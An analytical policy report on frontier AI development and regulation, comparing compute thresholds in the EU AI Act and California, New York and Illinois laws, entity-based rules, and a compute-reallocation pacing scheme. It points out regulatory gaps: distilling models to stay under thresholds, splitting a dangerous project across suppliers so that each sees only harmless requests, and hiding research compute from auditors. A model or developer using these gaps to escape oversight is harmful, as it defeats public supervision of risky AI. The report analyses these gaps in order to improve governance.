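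The Gulf states can afford huge data centers and have the energy to run them. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and American companies announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use five gigawatts, more than 15 times the power in Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX. But OpenAI was to operate the first large cluster there with Oracle, and American export rules apply to the chips. The Emirates would own an important site without necessarily learning how to make a frontier model.

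South Korea looks most promising of these, because it has experienced technology companies and a way to concentrate its support on the best team. It would still need to give most of its chips to one or two developers and let them run many failed experiments, which a government may find hard to defend to voters. A good start would be for a national team to train a model from scratch that scores above 32. That would beat the best open-weight models available in October, which anyone in the country could have downloaded for free.

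#### Companies that combine models

Companies such as Sakana AI and OpenRouter lack a strong model of their own, so they depend on suppliers that can raise prices, cut them off or offer a similar system themselves. To reach the frontier without those suppliers, such a company would have to get much more out of weaker models. In October, the best models with downloadable weights scored 32 on the index. Gemini 4 Neon now scores 61, so a system combining them would have to add 29 points to match it. If Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were included, the gap would be 14 points.

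Fowler and colleagues' perfect router gained 6.4 points, and Meng and Zhang's system gained nine. Points on their tests aren't equivalent to points on this index, but the gains look too small to close even the 14-point gap. Sakana AI would be a serious candidate if it got a system made entirely of open-weight models to score 55 or more on the secret tests.

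## What export controls and AI laws treat as the key input

A government that wants to slow or supervise frontier AI has to choose what to control or measure. Chip export controls make most sense if rivals can't easily substitute for compute. Laws that apply above a set amount of training compute depend on the weaker assumption that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Rules for large developers treat the organisation as the key input, while limits on model access and distillation are based on the assumption that capability spreads through finished models.

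### Restricting chips and restricting models

Governments can restrict chips because so few companies and countries control them. In 2025, IAPS estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15%. It also estimated that Nvidia had 80–95% of the AI chip market and that TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors.

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued that scarcity would make Chinese developers more efficient, and that they would be formidable once China could also make its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips and most new methods would come from universities. This is a good argument against the view that scarcity helps overall, but it is less convincing about the long run, because a developer could fall behind now and still benefit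 later from what it learned.

The American government has also restricted finished models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says that by August the government was regularly preventing the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials judge a model by its compute, its developer or its abilities.

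People in Washington told Qian that they wanted both tighter export controls and stronger measures against distillation to widen the US lead over China, but none of them could say how big a lead would be enough. Asking for both makes sense if nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from its own research and how much from copying.

### The triggers in the laws

| Law | Training compute | Test of the company |
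|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the European Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |

The EU places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. It must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed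 to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains.

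This rule measures the compute used to modify a model, which can be very different from the modification's effect. Suppose Alibaba trained its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10 trillion tokens, which would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into that model would have added roughly 0.1% to that total, far less than a third, even including the compute to run R1. Yet it gave the model much of R1's skill at mathematics.

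California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold must publish a transparency report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change these definitions.

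New York's RAISE Act originally identified large developers partly by whether they had spent over $100 million on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

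Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds and adds an independent audit, which large developers must pay for every year from 2028. They must also file a disclosure statement from January 2027.

### Why laws count FLOP

A developer can work out its training compute before it starts. If it plans to train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of data, the usual formula (six times the parameters times the tokens) gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer then knows that the state laws will apply, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. An outsider can also roughly check the figure. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give two ways to estimate it, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture.

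A high compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will presumably be well behind the frontier.

Applying the thresholds to Epoch AI's estimates for some older models gives odd results.

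| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Score on Epoch AI's index | Above the EU threshold | Above the state threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |

The EU threshold covers GPT-4 but not the far more capable Kimi K2.5, and the state threshold covers only Grok 4, which scored lower than two models that the threshold leaves out. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the estimate for Kimi K2.5 would have to be too low by almost half for the model to reach the EU threshold. The Commission could still add Kimi K2.5 by decision.

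Better methods will make this worse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶ in a year, and the state laws won't cover developers who match it after that. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, this would take about seven months.

Training compute also excludes the inference compute used to generate each answer, which made a large difference to the score of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a similar point about OpenAI's o1, which came out while California's governor was deciding on an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

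They also think the number will get harder to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release, and lawmakers have to decide which of these count. When they wrote, observers put post-training at 10–20% of a model's training compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, and pre-training only 7%. The state laws count reinforcement learning, but they don't settle whether to count compute used for artificial data or failed runs.

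Distillation is the easiest way to stay under a threshold. New York's original RAISE Act tried to address this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. On H800 chips at 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/45 of the main threshold. The clause would still have missed the cheapest cases, since distilling R1 into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen would cost about $1,000 at those prices. The amended act dropped the clause.

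### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than individual models, for instance once a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute passes some amount. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, because financial products change too quickly for rules about each one. Only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, so the rules would still affect few firms. A company also couldn't avoid the rules by keeping a model just below a FLOP limit.

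The better argument for regulating whole companies is that some of the danger has little to do with any particular model. A developer might leak a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, and company-wide rules can deal with both. This fits the evidence that the ability to develop models belongs to an organisation and carries over from one model to the next.

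The state laws are only partly entity-based. A company's revenue determines how heavy its duties are, but the company has no duties until it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and then only for models above that threshold. Revenue is also a poor measure of who can build frontier AI. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so it could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the duties of a large developer. New York's original test, which was based on compute spending, would have been more likely to cover the company.

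Efficient developers make a spending threshold hard to set, though. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 probably took only $100–140 million of research compute. A $1 billion threshold would miss Moonshot, while one at $100 million would also cover MiniMax and probably many companies that are no threat to the leaders. A rise in chip prices, like the one in 2026, would also push companies over the threshold without making anyone's research more dangerous.

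A spending test has some of the same faults as a FLOP test, but they probably matter less for a company at the frontier. One very efficient model can fall below a compute threshold, but the company that made it will rarely spend little enough in a year to fall below a spending threshold.

### When a firm only trains the orchestrator

Suppose a startup builds a product like Fugu-Ultra. It downloads the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, spends a month training it on two H100s to write plans, and pays three American companies for access to their frontier models. The month of training uses at most 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Together with the 4 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the original model, the total is less than 0.5% of the state threshold.

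| Rules | The startup | Its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No duties as a frontier developer | Duties for their own models |
| EU AI Act | Duties for the combined system, depending on its use | Duties for their own models |
| A spending test | Probably none, because it spends little | Duties for the whole company |

Under the state laws, the startup isn't a frontier developer, however much money it makes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's definition excludes companies that only build on other developers' models, including through paid access.

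All three laws say that a supplier releases its model when it makes the model available for "combination with other software". Each supplier's plan must therefore deal with its model's catastrophic risks, including harm through a combined system if the model materially contributed to it. But nobody has to test the startup's product as a whole. Each supplier sees only the requests that reach its own model, so a dangerous project split among three suppliers might look harmless to each of them. If something goes wrong, the startup can report it, as any member of the public can, but it doesn't have to.

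The EU comes closer to making someone responsible for systems that combine models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the original developers normally keep their duties for the models, while the company that combines them takes on duties for the resulting system. The company's duties depend mostly on how customers use the system, for example in an application the AI Act classes as high-risk, so it could have few duties for a very capable general assistant.

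The startup wouldn't become the provider of a modified Qwen model either, because its training used only about 1% of the original compute. The Commission's power to add models by decision may not fill this gap, because it covers models rather than systems that combine them, and it's unclear whether a small orchestrator has the capabilities of the much larger models it calls.

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise model-based rules partly because modern systems combine several models, but the trigger they propose would probably miss a startup that combines other companies' models. It would cover Google or OpenAI if either combined the models itself. To cover an independent company, lawmakers would have to count what it pays for access to models as spending on compute, and even then only a large customer would qualify.

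For now, this gap is probably small. Combined systems have usually beaten their best member by only a few points, so a supplier's own tests should reveal most of what the system can do. The gap would matter much more if a startup could match a restricted frontier model using only weaker ones.

### Moving compute from research to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes regulating how a company uses its compute, regardless of the total, so that AI companies can slow their progress in a way that outsiders can check. In its example, the share of a company's compute used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51% after the slowdown. An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute for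 inference.

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, each company would log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the type of chip and the hours used. It would convert the total to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. A job that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work even if it also improves safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish how its compute was split between the two categories, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. An outside auditor would check the published information.

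Going from 66% to 20% leaves researchers with about 30% of their former compute. With equal weights and the same staff, the CES formula implies that research would slow to roughly 47% of its former pace if s is 0.5, 55% if s is 1 and 60% if s is 2. The proposal would therefore slow research noticeably whichever economists are right about substitution. The cut would be larger where AI systems do much of the research, because the scheme also limits the compute that runs them.

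The slowdown wouldn't last if the company kept buying chips. If its total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, then after about 15 months 20% of the total would be as much compute as 66% was at the start. A lasting limit would have to keep lowering the share or cap the amount of compute.

A company could also cheat by renting chips outside the system or labeling research as something else, and Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method couldn't withstand determined cheating. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, hidden work could still add almost a third to a 20% allowance. They suggest putting the figures in the plans that California already requires, and later in financial reports, where false statements carry more serious penalties.

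### Models behind the frontier

All these rules focus on a few leading companies. An essay from the research institute RAND argues that governance must also cover the open-weight models and agents that millions of people already use. AI can copy itself, work fast and remember a great deal, so it can be powerful at an ordinary level of intelligence. The essay also claims that these models and agents together already amount to a distributed superintelligence. The experiments on combining models give little support to this claim, since teams of agents often do worse than a single agent.

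The narrower argument, that a dangerous skill in frontier models will soon be available to anyone who can download a model, is much stronger. In cybersecurity, open-weight models have matched the best closed models within four to seven months. California's legislators wrote their law to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but added that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

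A threshold that rises with the frontier would exclude more of these models each year, even as they become more capable. A fixed threshold would cover more of them, but many developers would have to comply for models that pose little danger. Testing models for specific dangerous skills would avoid some of these problems, but it can only happen after a model has been trained, and developers can't take back weights they have already released.
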